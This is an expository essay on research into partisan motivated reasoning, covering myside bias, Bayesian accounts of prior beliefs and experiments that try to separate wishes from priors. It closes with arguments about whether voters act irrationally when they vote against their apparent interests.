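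Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019). They agreed that most of the researchers had not set out to test a theory about liberals and conservatives, but counted this as a strength because it gave them little reason to tilt the results. They also pointed out that most social psychologists are liberal, and might just as easily have overlooked issues that would embarrass liberals. They added that nobody could draw a representative sample of political issues, because nobody could list them all.

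Their best answer is that a fair comparison has to use issues both sides care about, and that caring equally does not guarantee equal bias. If Democrats had judged policies by their content while Republicans followed their party, the experiments would have detected the difference. This seems right, but it answers a narrower question than the one Baron and Jost raised. The experiments show that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased when each has a stake in the conclusion, but not how often each side is in that position outside the laboratory.

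Baron and Jost also argued that it can be rational to judge new information by existing beliefs, so the experiments may not measure bias. Ditto's team conceded part of this for policies like those Cohen tested, because a person who knows little about a proposal may reasonably trust a party's endorsement.

The two teams suspected psychologists of opposite biases. Baron and Jost thought that psychologists felt pressure to treat left and right as equivalent. Ditto's team thought that psychologists might be slow to see the faults of liberals. They cited a 1975 matched-information experiment in which liberal psychologists rated a manuscript as better research when its results favoured a left-wing group. The team also accepted that a preference for finding both sides equal would do just as much damage.

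Baron and Jost also argue that liberals are less biased because their beliefs are closer to the facts. Ditto's team replied that accuracy and bias are different, because two people can reason in the same way even though only one of them is right. Liberals and conservatives may differ in accuracy because they process information differently or choose different sources, or because one side's media are less reliable.

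Democrats' advantage at telling true headlines from false ones is likewise a difference in accuracy. It could greatly affect how the two sides vote, but it is compatible with equal bias in the matched experiments.

Ditto's team also warned against treating conservatives as a single psychological type. Psychologists have often found that conservatives have a stronger need for security and certainty, so one might expect them to be more rigid. This pattern holds in Western countries, and more for social than for economic conservatism. In formerly Communist countries, people with these needs tend to be on the left. Even if American conservatives proved more biased on some measure, right-wing politics would not necessarily be the reason.

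Ditto, the lead author of the 2018 meta-analysis, has since moved away from asking which side is less rational. In *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) review evidence that partisans seek out, believe and remember information that suits their side. They think both wishes and ordinary reasoning from prior beliefs contribute. They advise researchers to measure what causes this favouritism rather than rule on whether it is rational. They would rather judge political thinking by its practical effects on people's wellbeing and on democratic government. People who cite the 2018 meta-analysis as proof that one party's voters are rational therefore claim more than Ditto does.

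### Whether clever people are less biased

Stanovich, West and Toplak concluded in 2013 that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with intelligence, though people who think opposing voters are biased often assume that more intelligent voters would be less biased.

Stanovich and West ran a matched-information experiment with countries in place of parties. They told some participants that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other participants read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was this dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% thought Germany should go ahead. The figures were real ones for the Ford Explorer. Participants with above-average intelligence favoured their own country's car as much as the rest did. Stanovich and West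 also looked at 15 beliefs that suited the people who held them, such as smokers' doubts about the harm of second-hand smoke. The bias was not smaller in the more intelligent group for any of the 15.

Nearly all these participants were university students, so even the "less intelligent" group was fairly able, and a wider range of people might have shown a stronger link. Intelligence also helps when people are told to set their opinions aside. For example, the argument "everything people smoke is good for their health; people smoke cigarettes; so cigarettes are good for their health" has a false conclusion that follows from its premises. More intelligent people judge such arguments better when told to consider only whether the conclusion follows. Participants in the car experiment got no such instruction, and neither do voters reading the news. Intelligent people seem to be better at setting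 their opinions aside but no better at noticing when they should.

*The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) reports that thinking dispositions such as open-mindedness do not reduce the bias either, and that people who show a lot of myside bias on one issue do not necessarily show much on an unrelated one. If so, someone who is very one-sided about gun control may be fair about trade, and it makes little sense to sort voters into biased and unbiased thinkers.

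Some researchers have argued that ability makes partisan bias worse. They were trying to explain why, in American surveys, Democrats and Republicans with more education or scientific knowledge disagree more than those with less on questions such as the dangers of climate change or fracking. Dan Kahan of Yale proposed that everyone uses their abilities to defend their side, and that people with more ability do it better.

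In a 2013 experiment, Kahan gave Americans the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and described it as a measure of open-minded thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. The gap was largest among people who had scored highest on the test.

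In 2017, Kahan and three colleagues reported a similar result for numeracy, or skill with numbers, and called it motivated numeracy. Their participants interpreted tables of results about politically charged questions such as gun control. A hypothetical table about a ban on carrying handguns illustrates how skill could drive people apart. Among 200 cities with the ban, crime fell in 150 and rose in 50. Among 50 cities without it, crime fell in 45 and rose in 5. At a glance the ban looks successful, because 150 is the biggest number, but crime fell in 75% of the cities with the ban and 90% of those without.

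A supporter of gun control who is good at arithmetic may like the 150 and stop there. An equally numerate opponent dislikes it, so they check the proportions and find the mistake. People who are bad at arithmetic will tend to give the wrong answer whichever side they are on. The two sides therefore disagree most among people who are good at arithmetic.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, listed six other studies that found that ability widened the gap between partisans' judgements, and one that did not. They doubted the usual interpretation because evidence that favours a party often also fits what its supporters already believe. So they measured those beliefs and calculated how far each person should have changed them.

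In their first study, 501 Americans read 16 political statements, half of them flattering to each party. One true statement was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump. Participants said how likely each statement was to be true, and then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. Later they judged the statements again. Bayes' rule gives the probability they should have reached. If T means that the statement is true and S is the signal, then

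P(T given S) = P(T) × P(S given T) ÷ [P(T) × P(S given T) + P(not T) × P(S given not T)].

Suppose Jane thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, then sees the word TRUE from a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The chance that the statement is true and she sees TRUE is 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.4. The chance that it is false and she sees TRUE is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13. Dividing 0.4 by the total, about 0.53, shows that Jane should now be 75% sure. If she says 80%, her estimate is five points too high. A politically biased person would adjust too much when the signal favoured their party and too little when it did not.

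Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the right answer, though the link was small. They responded a little more to welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones than low scorers did, mostly because low scorers moved too little on good news for their party and too far on bad news. The resulting pattern resembles Kahan's effect. Tappin and colleagues got much the same result from another 1,004 people, who estimated for themselves how reliable the signals were.

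This does not refute Kahan, because Tappin and colleagues measured what people believed afterwards, whereas Kahan measured what they thought of the evidence, and people sometimes criticise evidence but still change their minds because of it. The statements were also about less entrenched subjects than gun control. And a single word gives clever partisans little to use their ability on, since it has no method to criticise or table to reinterpret. The safest conclusion is that ability gives little protection against marking down unwelcome evidence, and that it is unclear how often ability makes this bias worse.

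### How the choice of questions decides which party looks ignorant

Opposing voters might be even-handed with evidence and still know very little. Stanovich answers this charge in his Quillette essay by citing two current-events quizzes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, with questions such as where Egypt is on a map and how many Supreme Court justices are women.

| Pew quiz | Questions | Republicans did better on | Democrats did better on | Republicans' average score | Democrats' average score |
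|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

Republicans scored very slightly higher both times, and independents scored about the same as the two parties. But in 2015, asking only the five questions on which Democrats did better would have made Republicans look ignorant, and asking only the other seven would have made Democrats look ignorant, even though the questions were fair and the answer key correct.

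Some questions favour one side because the true answer is unwelcome to the other. Stanovich describes a 2011 study in which Zeljka Buturovic and Daniel Klein put 17 statements about economics to more than 2,000 people online. Progressives found it harder to agree that rent control leads to housing shortages, while conservatives found it harder to agree that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. By Stanovich's count, eight statements were awkward for the left and nine for the right. Libertarians and the very conservative scored higher overall than liberals and progressives, but Buturovic and Klein stressed how much such results depend on which questions are asked. Stanovich concludes only that there is no evidence that conservatives know less economics.

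The same problem affects research on conspiracy theories. Early studies linked belief in them to the right, but Stanovich attributes this to the theories researchers asked about. His own test covers a mixture, including the moon landing, the 9/11 attacks and plots by oil and pharmaceutical companies, and he found no significant link with ideology.

Stanovich also disputes the idea that Democrats are "the party of science". He grants that conservatives are the ones who reject established science on climate change and evolution, but says critics chose those two examples because they embarrass Republicans. He says the left rejects the consensus on other topics, including the heritability of intelligence, the safety of genetically modified food, the use of phonics to teach reading, the size of the pay gap between men and women doing the same work, and the absence of bias against women in hiring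 for university science posts.

Several of these are disputed, and it is not clear that there is a consensus on hiring or pay to deny. He also placed the anti-vaccine movement mainly in Democratic towns, but that is out of date, because Republicans became the more reluctant party when Covid-19 vaccines arrived. His list shows that people on the left sometimes reject inconvenient science, but it cannot show that the two sides do so equally, because he too picked his examples.

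A better approach is to collect as many questions as possible. Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, assembled 187 factual questions from 47 American surveys between 1986 and 2016, with 162,083 answers. For each question they identified which party the correct answer favoured, and compared the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who answered correctly. For example, the federal budget deficit shrank from $255 billion to $22 billion during Bill Clinton's first term. In 1996, 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans knew that it had fallen.

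Gaps that large were unusual. On average, members of the party that a fact favoured were 6.5 percentage points more likely to know it, and fewer than a third of the gaps were larger than ten points. On 28% of the questions, they were less likely to know the fact than members of the other party. Many of the questions came from researchers looking for partisan differences, so the average gap for political facts in general may be smaller, though Roush and Sood acknowledge that they cannot be sure.

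A survey's answer options matter as well as its questions. One survey asked how many American soldiers had died in Iraq, and the correct answer, about 4,000, was the lowest of four options that went up to 20,000. This made the truth look like good news for a Republican president. If the other options had been lower, the same number could have looked like bad news.

Vague options also widen the gap, by about six and a half points. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.0% to 4.2% under a Republican president, and researchers ask whether it got better, got worse or stayed about the same. If a Democrat and a Republican both know the exact figures, the Democrat may still choose "worse" and the Republican "about the same". The researchers will then count one of them as ignorant. Some respondents may also know the right answer but give one that suits their party, and gaps shrink when researchers pay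 for correct answers.

Neither party looks well informed in Roush and Sood's collection, where about 42% of Democrats and about 42% of Republicans chose the correct answer to the average question.

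## When favouring one's own side is bias, and when it is sound inference

Baron and Jost object to matched-information experiments because it can be rational to judge new information by existing beliefs. Jonathan Koehler had made a formal argument of this kind before their dispute with Ditto's team, in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). A physicist who hears that a laboratory has measured a particle travelling faster than light will suspect the equipment, and she will usually be right. Partisans who rate unwelcome research as weaker may be doing the same thing.

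### Two readers of the same study

Suppose Maria is 90% sure that hiring more police reduces crime, and her neighbour Paul is only 10% sure. Before they see the result of a new study of the question, they agree that there is a 50% chance the study is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The researchers find that hiring more police does reduce crime.

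To decide how much to trust the study now, Maria has to ask how likely this result was if the study is sound, and how likely it was if it isn't.

- If the study is sound, the researchers could have got this result in two ways. Either the policy works and they were right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or it doesn't work and they were wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Together that makes 0.82.
- If the study is unsound, the chance was 0.5 whatever the truth about policing.

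She thought the study equally likely to be sound or unsound, so the probability that it is sound is now 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5), or 62%.

Paul does the same calculation with his own prior. He thinks a sound study had a 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 chance of producing this result, so for him the probability that the study is sound is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5), or 26%. The result should raise Maria's confidence in the study and lower Paul's, although neither has found anything right or wrong with its methods.

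They should also revise their opinions of the policy. If the policy works, the chance of this result was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it doesn't, the chance was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. By Bayes' rule, Maria's confidence that the policy works should rise from 90% to (0.9 × 0.7) ÷ (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), or 95%. Paul's should rise from 10% to (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 21%, even though he now thinks the study is probably unsound.

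The same sums show what would have happened if the researchers had found that the policy doesn't work.

| Reader | Result of the study | Chance that the study is sound | Chance that the policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria (began at 90%) | It works | 62% | 95% |
| Maria | It doesn't work | 26% | 79% |
| Paul (began at 10%) | It works | 26% | 21% |
| Paul | It doesn't work | 62% | 5% |

If a psychologist swapped the study's results, as Lord and colleagues did in their death penalty experiment, Maria and Paul would each rate the study 36 points higher when it agreed with them. Both would be following Bayes' rule exactly, even though the gap looks like strong myside bias.

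Ditto and colleagues write that they chose the experiments for their meta-analysis partly because these were the least vulnerable to this explanation. But the explanation is hard to rule out entirely on familiar political subjects. Even in the experiment where participants watched a video of a protest, someone who already believed that campaigners on her own side were peaceful could reasonably use that belief to interpret an ambiguous scuffle.

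Maria and Paul could still make the mistake of using their priors twice. The result was 7/3 times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't, and this ratio is the same for both of them. Each should multiply their odds by it, which takes Maria from 9 to 1 up to 21 to 1, and Paul from 1 to 9 up to 7 to 27, or about 21%. Paul's doubts about the study are already included, because the ratio allows for a 50% chance that the study is unsound. If he first uses his prior to lower the probability that the study is sound to 26%, and then uses the 26% to decide how much the result should count, he ends up at about 15%.

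Dan Kahan takes a similar position in a 2015 blog post, *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, where he writes that people who want accurate beliefs should weigh new evidence by criteria independent of their priors. The example suggests that Kahan and his critics are each partly right. Readers who trusted a study equally to begin with can reasonably rate its quality differently because of their priors, but it should shift their odds by the same amount. Psychologists have mostly collected ratings of quality, so a gap between the two sides' ratings is weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

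Reading an equally credible study with the opposite result would bring Maria back to 90% and Paul back to 10%. Mixed evidence should therefore not drive these two apart, but the students in the death penalty experiment said it had made them more extreme. The students may still have been rational. Williams cites work by Benoît and Dubra showing that in more complicated situations, mixed evidence can push people further apart even when they all want only the truth.

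### Why a wish and a prior look the same

Tom, the builder who needs the mayor's policing plan to look like a success, has no earlier evidence about policing, so an honest estimate would be 50%. Suppose that his wish for the plan to work makes him multiply the odds by nine, so he says he is 90% sure, like Maria. The study alone should take him to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, but multiplying by nine gives odds of 21 to 1, or 95%. His wish also makes a study that agrees with him look better, so he thinks the study is 62% likely to be sound. Maria got the same figures, so someone who saw only their answers could not tell which of them was biased.

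Tom's case is an instance of a general result in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, by the political scientist Andrew Little. In his model, anyone who reasons from a motive has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person with different priors and no motive who would hold identical beliefs after any evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to news therefore cannot reveal motivated reasoning. People who defend opposing voters on Bayesian grounds sometimes forget that it cannot rule out motivated reasoning either, since partisans whose responses fit Bayes' rule may still have had a motive.

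In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), Little describes how a wish about one thing can distort beliefs about another. A newspaper reports that a politician has abused her office. A reader who likes her wants to keep thinking well of her, but he also wants his beliefs to be consistent, so he concludes that the newspaper is biased, though he may have had no feelings about it before. Paul lowered his opinion of the study in a similar way, but he started from a belief rather than a wish.

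Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same difficulty throughout research on climate change. In one experiment, Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Democrats became more convinced of this, and so did Republicans who knew little about the subject, but well-informed Republicans did not change their views. They may have rejected the message because it contradicted what they wanted to believe. They may equally have wanted the truth but had little faith in climate scientists, so a message about what those scientists think gave them no reason to change their minds.

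People who respond to a message by moving away from its position may still be reasoning properly. Zhou gave Republicans one of eight messages from a former congressman calling for government action on climate change. None of the messages raised support for action, and three lowered it. Druckman and McGrath point out that it makes sense for listeners to do the opposite of what a speaker advises if they think the speaker is knowledgeable but has goals opposed to their own. A trade unionist might treat advice from an employers' federation this way.

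If people reject a claim because they distrust its source, a campaigner may persuade them through a messenger they find credible, but if they don't want the claim to be true, the campaigner has to deal with whatever makes it unwelcome. Even fair-minded reasoning can lead to false beliefs when the evidence is bad. When Sander van der Linden showed people a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory, liberals and conservatives alike became less likely to think that scientists agree about climate change.

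Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, explain why random assignment does not isolate the effect of political motivation in two standard designs. Swapping a study's result also changes whether it fits what participants already believe, and swapping the party that supports a policy also gives them information about the policy. In both cases, researchers change at least two things at once and can't tell which one had the effect.

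### Experiments that try to separate the two

Little's equivalence result covers people's responses to evidence in general, so researchers have looked for special situations in which wanting something to be true should have a different effect from already believing it. Tappin and colleagues tried using TRUE and FALSE signals with a known error rate, but the error rate of political news isn't known.

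#### News that carries no information about its source

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed a message from which a rational person would learn nothing about whether to trust the messenger. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions of fact on nine political subjects, including crime under Barack Obama, the effect of gun laws on homicides, and racial discrimination by employers. For each question, they gave the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants estimated how likely it was to be from True News.

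Suppose Maria estimates how many homicides a gun law prevented, picking a number that she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above as below. She then reads that the true figure is higher, in a message from either True News, which is always accurate, or Fake News, which is always false. If the message came from True News, the figure is higher, and if it came from Fake News, the figure is lower. She gave each possibility a 50% chance, so both sources were equally likely to send this message, and it should not change her opinion of which one did. This holds however strong her views are, because the number she picked already reflects them.

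Participants nonetheless thought that messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party, with a margin of error of about one point. The gap was clear on eight of the nine subjects and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral subjects, ratings fell between those for welcome and unwelcome political messages, so people seem to have trusted good news too much and bad news too little. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same results.

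The design depends on people honestly reporting their middle estimate. A Republican who thought that crime had risen sharply under Obama, but gave a moderate number to seem reasonable, would have good grounds to believe a message that the true figure was higher. Thaler checked for this kind of misreporting and found it unlikely to explain the results. The study is probably the best evidence that wishes affect how people treat political news, independently of their existing beliefs. The effect is moderate, and someone with a bias of this size would still learn a lot from good evidence.

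Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions*, tried to remove the motive instead. They told one group of participants a fact that might bear on a moral or political belief and asked what they now believed. They gave the other group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what they would believe if it were true. People have less reason to resist a hypothetical, because agreeing that it would matter commits them to nothing. Participants changed their beliefs less in response to the real fact, especially when it was unfavourable to their view. But this comparison isolates motivated reasoning only if the people told the real fact believe it. They can doubt it, unlike people asked to suppose it is true, and Paul has shown that doubting an unwelcome claim is sometimes reasonable.

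#### Changing the order of information

Salvatore Nunnari and Andrew Little use a different property of Bayes' rule in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning* (2025), that the order in which a rational person receives two pieces of information does not affect what she ends up believing.

Suppose a voter is undecided about a ballot measure. His party's endorsement triples the odds he gives to the measure being good, and a critical argument halves them. If he counts both, he ends up at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, whichever he hears first. But suppose he is inclined to defend his party. If he hears the endorsement first, he ignores the criticism and stays at 3 to 1, or 75%. If he hears the criticism first, he has no reason yet to ignore it and ends up at 60%. A difference between the two results would suggest that the endorsement had changed how he judged the argument.

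Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans for an experiment on endorsements. Each participant considered six real state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal to bring ranked-choice voting to Colorado. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians from both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against the measure. Some saw the politicians' positions first, and others saw the argument first. Before and after seeing this information, they gave the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would vote for the measure.

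Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to support a position when their own side endorsed it than when the other side did. Reading an argument in favour rather than one against raised that chance by only 5.5 points. Participants also found arguments that agreed with their earlier opinion about 10 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. They seem to have treated their party's opinion as useful information and then read the arguments fairly, though many researchers would have taken these results as evidence of partisan bias. Endorsements had no more effect when people saw them before the argument than when they saw them after it. The estimated difference was 0.8 points in the opposite direction from the one bias would predict, and the data ruled out a difference in the predicted direction of more than about one point.

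The researchers' other experiment also had 1,500 participants, but none learned what either party thought. Each wrote an argument about three ballot measures, on a side the researchers assigned at random, and could win a bonus for being persuasive. Before writing, they read four short pieces of information about the measure. Some already knew which side they would argue, and others found out after reading.

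Both groups persuaded themselves to some extent. Among people who learned their side only after reading, those who argued in favour rated their own chance of voting for the measure 7.1 percentage points higher than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was 11.8 points. Both gaps are adjusted for each person's initial answer. Little and Nunnari sometimes write them as percentages, but they are points on a 0-to-100 scale, not the share of people who changed their vote.

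The evidence of motivated reasoning is the 4.7-point difference between the two gaps. People who learned their side late may have moved by 7 points because writing an argument made them think of reasons they had overlooked. But the groups saw the same kinds of information and had the same task, so knowing the side early must have changed how people read. During the reading, participants who knew they would argue in favour moved about two points in that direction, relative to those who knew they would argue against. This accounts for about half of the 4.7-point difference, but the researchers chose this test after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Participants did not clearly remember helpful information better than unhelpful information.

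Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing causes more motivated reasoning than party loyalty does, and suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to it than ordinary voters. That is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it for the subjects that divide voters most. They required measures with politicians from both parties on both sides, which ruled out abortion and immigration, where nearly everyone knows the parties' positions. Thaler used divisive subjects and found a bias without asking anyone to argue. Party loyalty may have little effect on how people read about ranked-choice voting but a considerable effect on how they read about crime under a president they voted against.

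*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports experiments with information about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law. The finding in its title fits the idea that how people respond to evidence depends on the setting as well as the person. A voter who dismisses a fact during a heated argument may accept it when reading alone.

### Williams's case for partisan motivated reasoning

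The philosopher Daniel Williams accepts most of the critics' points about the experiments, including that the results fit an account in which party supporters want the truth but meet different information, trust different sources and start with different priors. He doubts that cleverer experiments will settle the matter, because someone with enough imagination can always make participants' behaviour look reasonable by attributing suitable beliefs to them. He argues that researchers should instead ask, as scientists do elsewhere, which theory explains more of the evidence with fewer special assumptions.

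Williams's own theory is that supporting a party makes people behave like its press secretary. People who identify with a party come to share its interests, so they want to make the case for it, and wanting to make a case biases what they believe. A good press secretary seldom invents things, because nobody would listen. She accepts facts she can't deny and presents them as favourably as she can. Williams therefore expects partisans to respond to strong evidence but disagree about what it means.

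Considerable evidence supports this pattern. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties and that no weapons of mass destruction had been found, but they disagreed about whether the number was high and why nobody had found the weapons. When the economy is so bad that everyone admits it, partisans disagree about who is to blame. When supporters have to admit that their leader behaved badly, they remember worse behaviour by the other side's leader.

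Voters may accept bad news about their own party in other countries too. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, Onishi (2026) studied Partygate, the British scandal over gatherings in Downing Street during the Covid-19 lockdowns. A damaging video came out unexpectedly during a national survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government lower afterwards. Onishi argues that partisans have little room for motivated reasoning when both the evidence of serious misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear.

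The theory also explains why partisans hold unpleasant beliefs, such as that the threats facing the country are worse than they are. People who believed whatever made them happy would not exaggerate these threats, but a press secretary whose party promises to deal with them has good reason to.

Williams has two main objections to the rival view that partisans merely trust different sources. First, much partisan media is obviously slanted, and people who only wanted the truth would be wary of it. Second, sports fans, ethnic groups and countries at war show the same favouritism, and it would be a strange coincidence if the cause were always just that people had seen different information.

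The objection about slanted media is weaker than it looks, because people who think their own side sees the world as it is will not notice that its newspapers are slanted, and so can trust them sincerely. The comparison with sport is better, because football supporters who disagree about whether the referee was fair have usually watched the same match, though they may have arrived with different opinions of the teams.

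The theory is also so flexible that it is hard to say what result would count against it. Williams treats it as support when partisans resist evidence, and also when they accept evidence but reinterpret it. He does admit that partisans often avoid hearing what the other side thinks, which fits the theory poorly, because a press secretary would want to know in order to prepare an answer.

Little and Nunnari's later results suggest where the theory works. Participants who had to make a case read the information in a biased way, as Williams would expect. But he also expects people's thinking to change when they are reminded of their party, and seeing its endorsement did not change how participants read the arguments. Williams says his theory mainly concerns citizens who are highly engaged in politics, since many others have few policy opinions to defend. So even if he is right, his theory does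 not show that the average supporter of the other party is a motivated reasoner.

### Where the priors came from

Stanovich answers the critics' argument differently, because he thinks a prior should come from evidence rather than from what a person wishes were true. He grants that it is surprisingly hard to show that myside bias is a thinking error in any individual. But in his 2021 book *The Bias That Divides Us*, and in the Quillette essay drawn from it, he distinguishes testable beliefs, which a person holds because earlier evidence supports them, from convictions, which a person holds from commitment and wants to be true. He argues that the harmful kind of myside bias comes from judging new evidence by convictions.

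In his example, a psychology professor reviews a new study of how much genes contribute to differences in intelligence. The professor knows that earlier research found a substantial influence, but wishes it were zero. He uses his prior properly if he judges the study in light of the earlier research, but he substitutes his wish for the evidence if he judges it as though the influence were zero.

Maria's case shows how a conviction could distort someone's judgement before an experiment begins. Suppose she started out 50% sure that more police reduce crime, and has since read six studies like the one above, three finding that they do and three finding that they don't. The studies cancel out, so she should still be at 50%. But if she took in only the three she liked, she would be 93% sure of their conclusion. When a psychologist then hands her a seventh study, she may apply Bayes' rule perfectly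 and still reach an opinion that the full evidence doesn't justify. The psychologist's data would not show this, because her mistake was in how she read the earlier studies.

Williams's objection to Stanovich is that the experiments don't show how participants acquired their priors. Stanovich may be right that many priors come from wishes, but he can't cite the experiments as evidence for it. It also isn't enough that partisans disagree or that some of their beliefs are false, since misleading sources could explain both.

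The professor is a clear example because his wish conflicts with his evidence, and Stanovich stipulates which is which. But most partisans' wishes agree with their beliefs. To find out whether a Democrat's confidence in a gun law is a testable belief or a conviction, we would have to know what she had read, what she had ignored and what she would have concluded if the evidence had been the opposite.

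Stanovich has other grounds for thinking that political priors are often convictions. Political outlooks are partly heritable and are related to personality differences that appear early in life, and people pick up much of the rest from parents, friends and schools. He infers that people often haven't reasoned their way to their political opinions, even when they feel they have.

That is probably true, but it does not make the opinions irrational. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a parent or teacher told them, and they are right to. Whether a belief acquired on trust is reasonable depends on the reasons for the trust. The evidence that political beliefs cluster is more worrying. An American's opinion about abortion helps to predict their opinion about climate change and the minimum wage, although an answer to one question does not settle the others. This suggests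 that many people take their opinions from a group. Whether they are wrong to do so depends on how reliable the group is on each subject and on whether they had any reason to doubt it. Under the internalist standard that McKenna described, Maria may not be to blame now for ignoring the three studies if she has forgotten that they exist.

Kahan suggests separating the influence of politics from that of prior beliefs by studying new issues, on which neither Democrats nor Republicans have formed an opinion. If people judge evidence by their politics and not merely by their existing beliefs, the two groups should disagree about information on these issues too. Kahan's group did this kind of research on nanotechnology when few Americans knew what it was. But people who know nothing about nanotechnology may still have an opinion about whether new technologies, or the companies that sell them, are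 usually safe, so prior beliefs could also explain a disagreement.

A biased prior matters less if a person handles later evidence well. Starting from 10%, Paul would reach 21% after one favourable study, 38% after two and 59% after three. If he mistakenly counted his prior twice each time, he would reach only 33% after three. Kahan makes the same comparison in general terms. People whose priors affect the weight they give to evidence still learn, but more slowly, while people who weigh evidence entirely by their priors never change their minds. Little and Nunnari likewise regard a motive that affects only priors as the less serious kind. Their experiments could not detect such a motive, but people with different motives of this kind would eventually agree if they kept receiving the same information.

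But opposing voters often receive different information. Suppose Maria watches a channel that reports only the studies in favour of hiring police, and Paul watches one that reports only the studies against. If neither realises that the studies have been selected, each will become more certain of their view with every report, even though they respond correctly to every study they hear about. Little and Nunnari note that people mostly fail to allow for this kind of selection. Maria and Paul could correct it by swapping channels for a month, but each has what looks like a good reason to distrust the other's channel.

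## Whether a vote can be irrational given the voter's own aims

People who call opposing voters irrational often mean that those voters act against their own interests, which someone could do without being wrong about any facts. Stanovich addresses this complaint first in his Quillette essay, and his answer depends on what may count as a voter's aim.

### Stanovich's argument about aims

In outline, he argues:

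1. Acting rationally means acting in the way that best serves one's goals.
2. Those goals need be neither selfish nor material.
3. Voters may care about both a candidate's character and a candidate's worldview, and no rule fixes how much weight to give each.
4. Therefore, a voter who puts worldview ahead of character is not irrational for doing so.

The idea that rational action serves one's goals comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Decision theorists compare options by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible result to the chooser by its probability and adding up the products. Stanovich explains that "utility" here means something closer to worth than to usefulness or pleasure. If someone wins a kayaking trip in a raffle, its utility is what the trip is worth to her, whatever its price, and may be negative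 if she is afraid of water. The theory does not specify what people should want, so preserving forests for people not yet born counts as a goal in the same sense as getting a pay rise.

Stanovich applies this to the 2016 election by describing two worldviews. Clinton emphasised global concerns such as climate agreements and addressed voters as members of groups, a perspective Stanovich calls "Global and Groups". Trump's "Country and Citizen" perspective emphasised the nation and addressed voters as its citizens. Stanovich thinks no other pair of candidates that year would have differed so sharply, since Bernie Sanders criticised some trade deals and Jeb Bush favoured them. A voter with the Country and Citizen outlook who disliked Trump's temperament therefore had to give up a great deal to vote against him.

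### Whether poorer Republicans vote against their interests

The best-known version of the complaint that people vote against their interests comes from Thomas Frank's 2004 book *What's the Matter with Kansas?*, about working-class conservatives in his home state. Critics influenced by it say that people on low incomes who vote Republican act against their interests because they would receive more from the government under Democrats. Stanovich objects that this assumes a rational voter votes for her own financial gain. The professors and commentators who make the argument would say that they themselves vote for the good of others, or on large questions such as abortion and climate change, and a Republican on a low income may be doing the same.

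The biologist Jerry Coyne, who had thought Trump's voters irrational, found this argument persuasive. In *Why Trump voters weren't irrational* (2017), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he noted that he would vote for higher taxes on people with incomes like his own, and that liberals praise this kind of sacrifice. Some writers on the left also dislike the complaint that people vote against their own interests. The Russell Sage Foundation quotes the labour historian Dorothy Sue Cobble, who thinks stories about workers not knowing their own interests reek of "condescension and arrogance".

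Frank's own account is less insulting than the version Stanovich attacks. Frank (2020) restates it in *On the Uses of Expertise*, arguing that conservatives took over the language of populism through disputes about abortion, guns and schools, while Democrats neglected blue-collar voters to recruit affluent professionals. If neither party was offering these voters much economically, they gave up little by voting on abortion instead.

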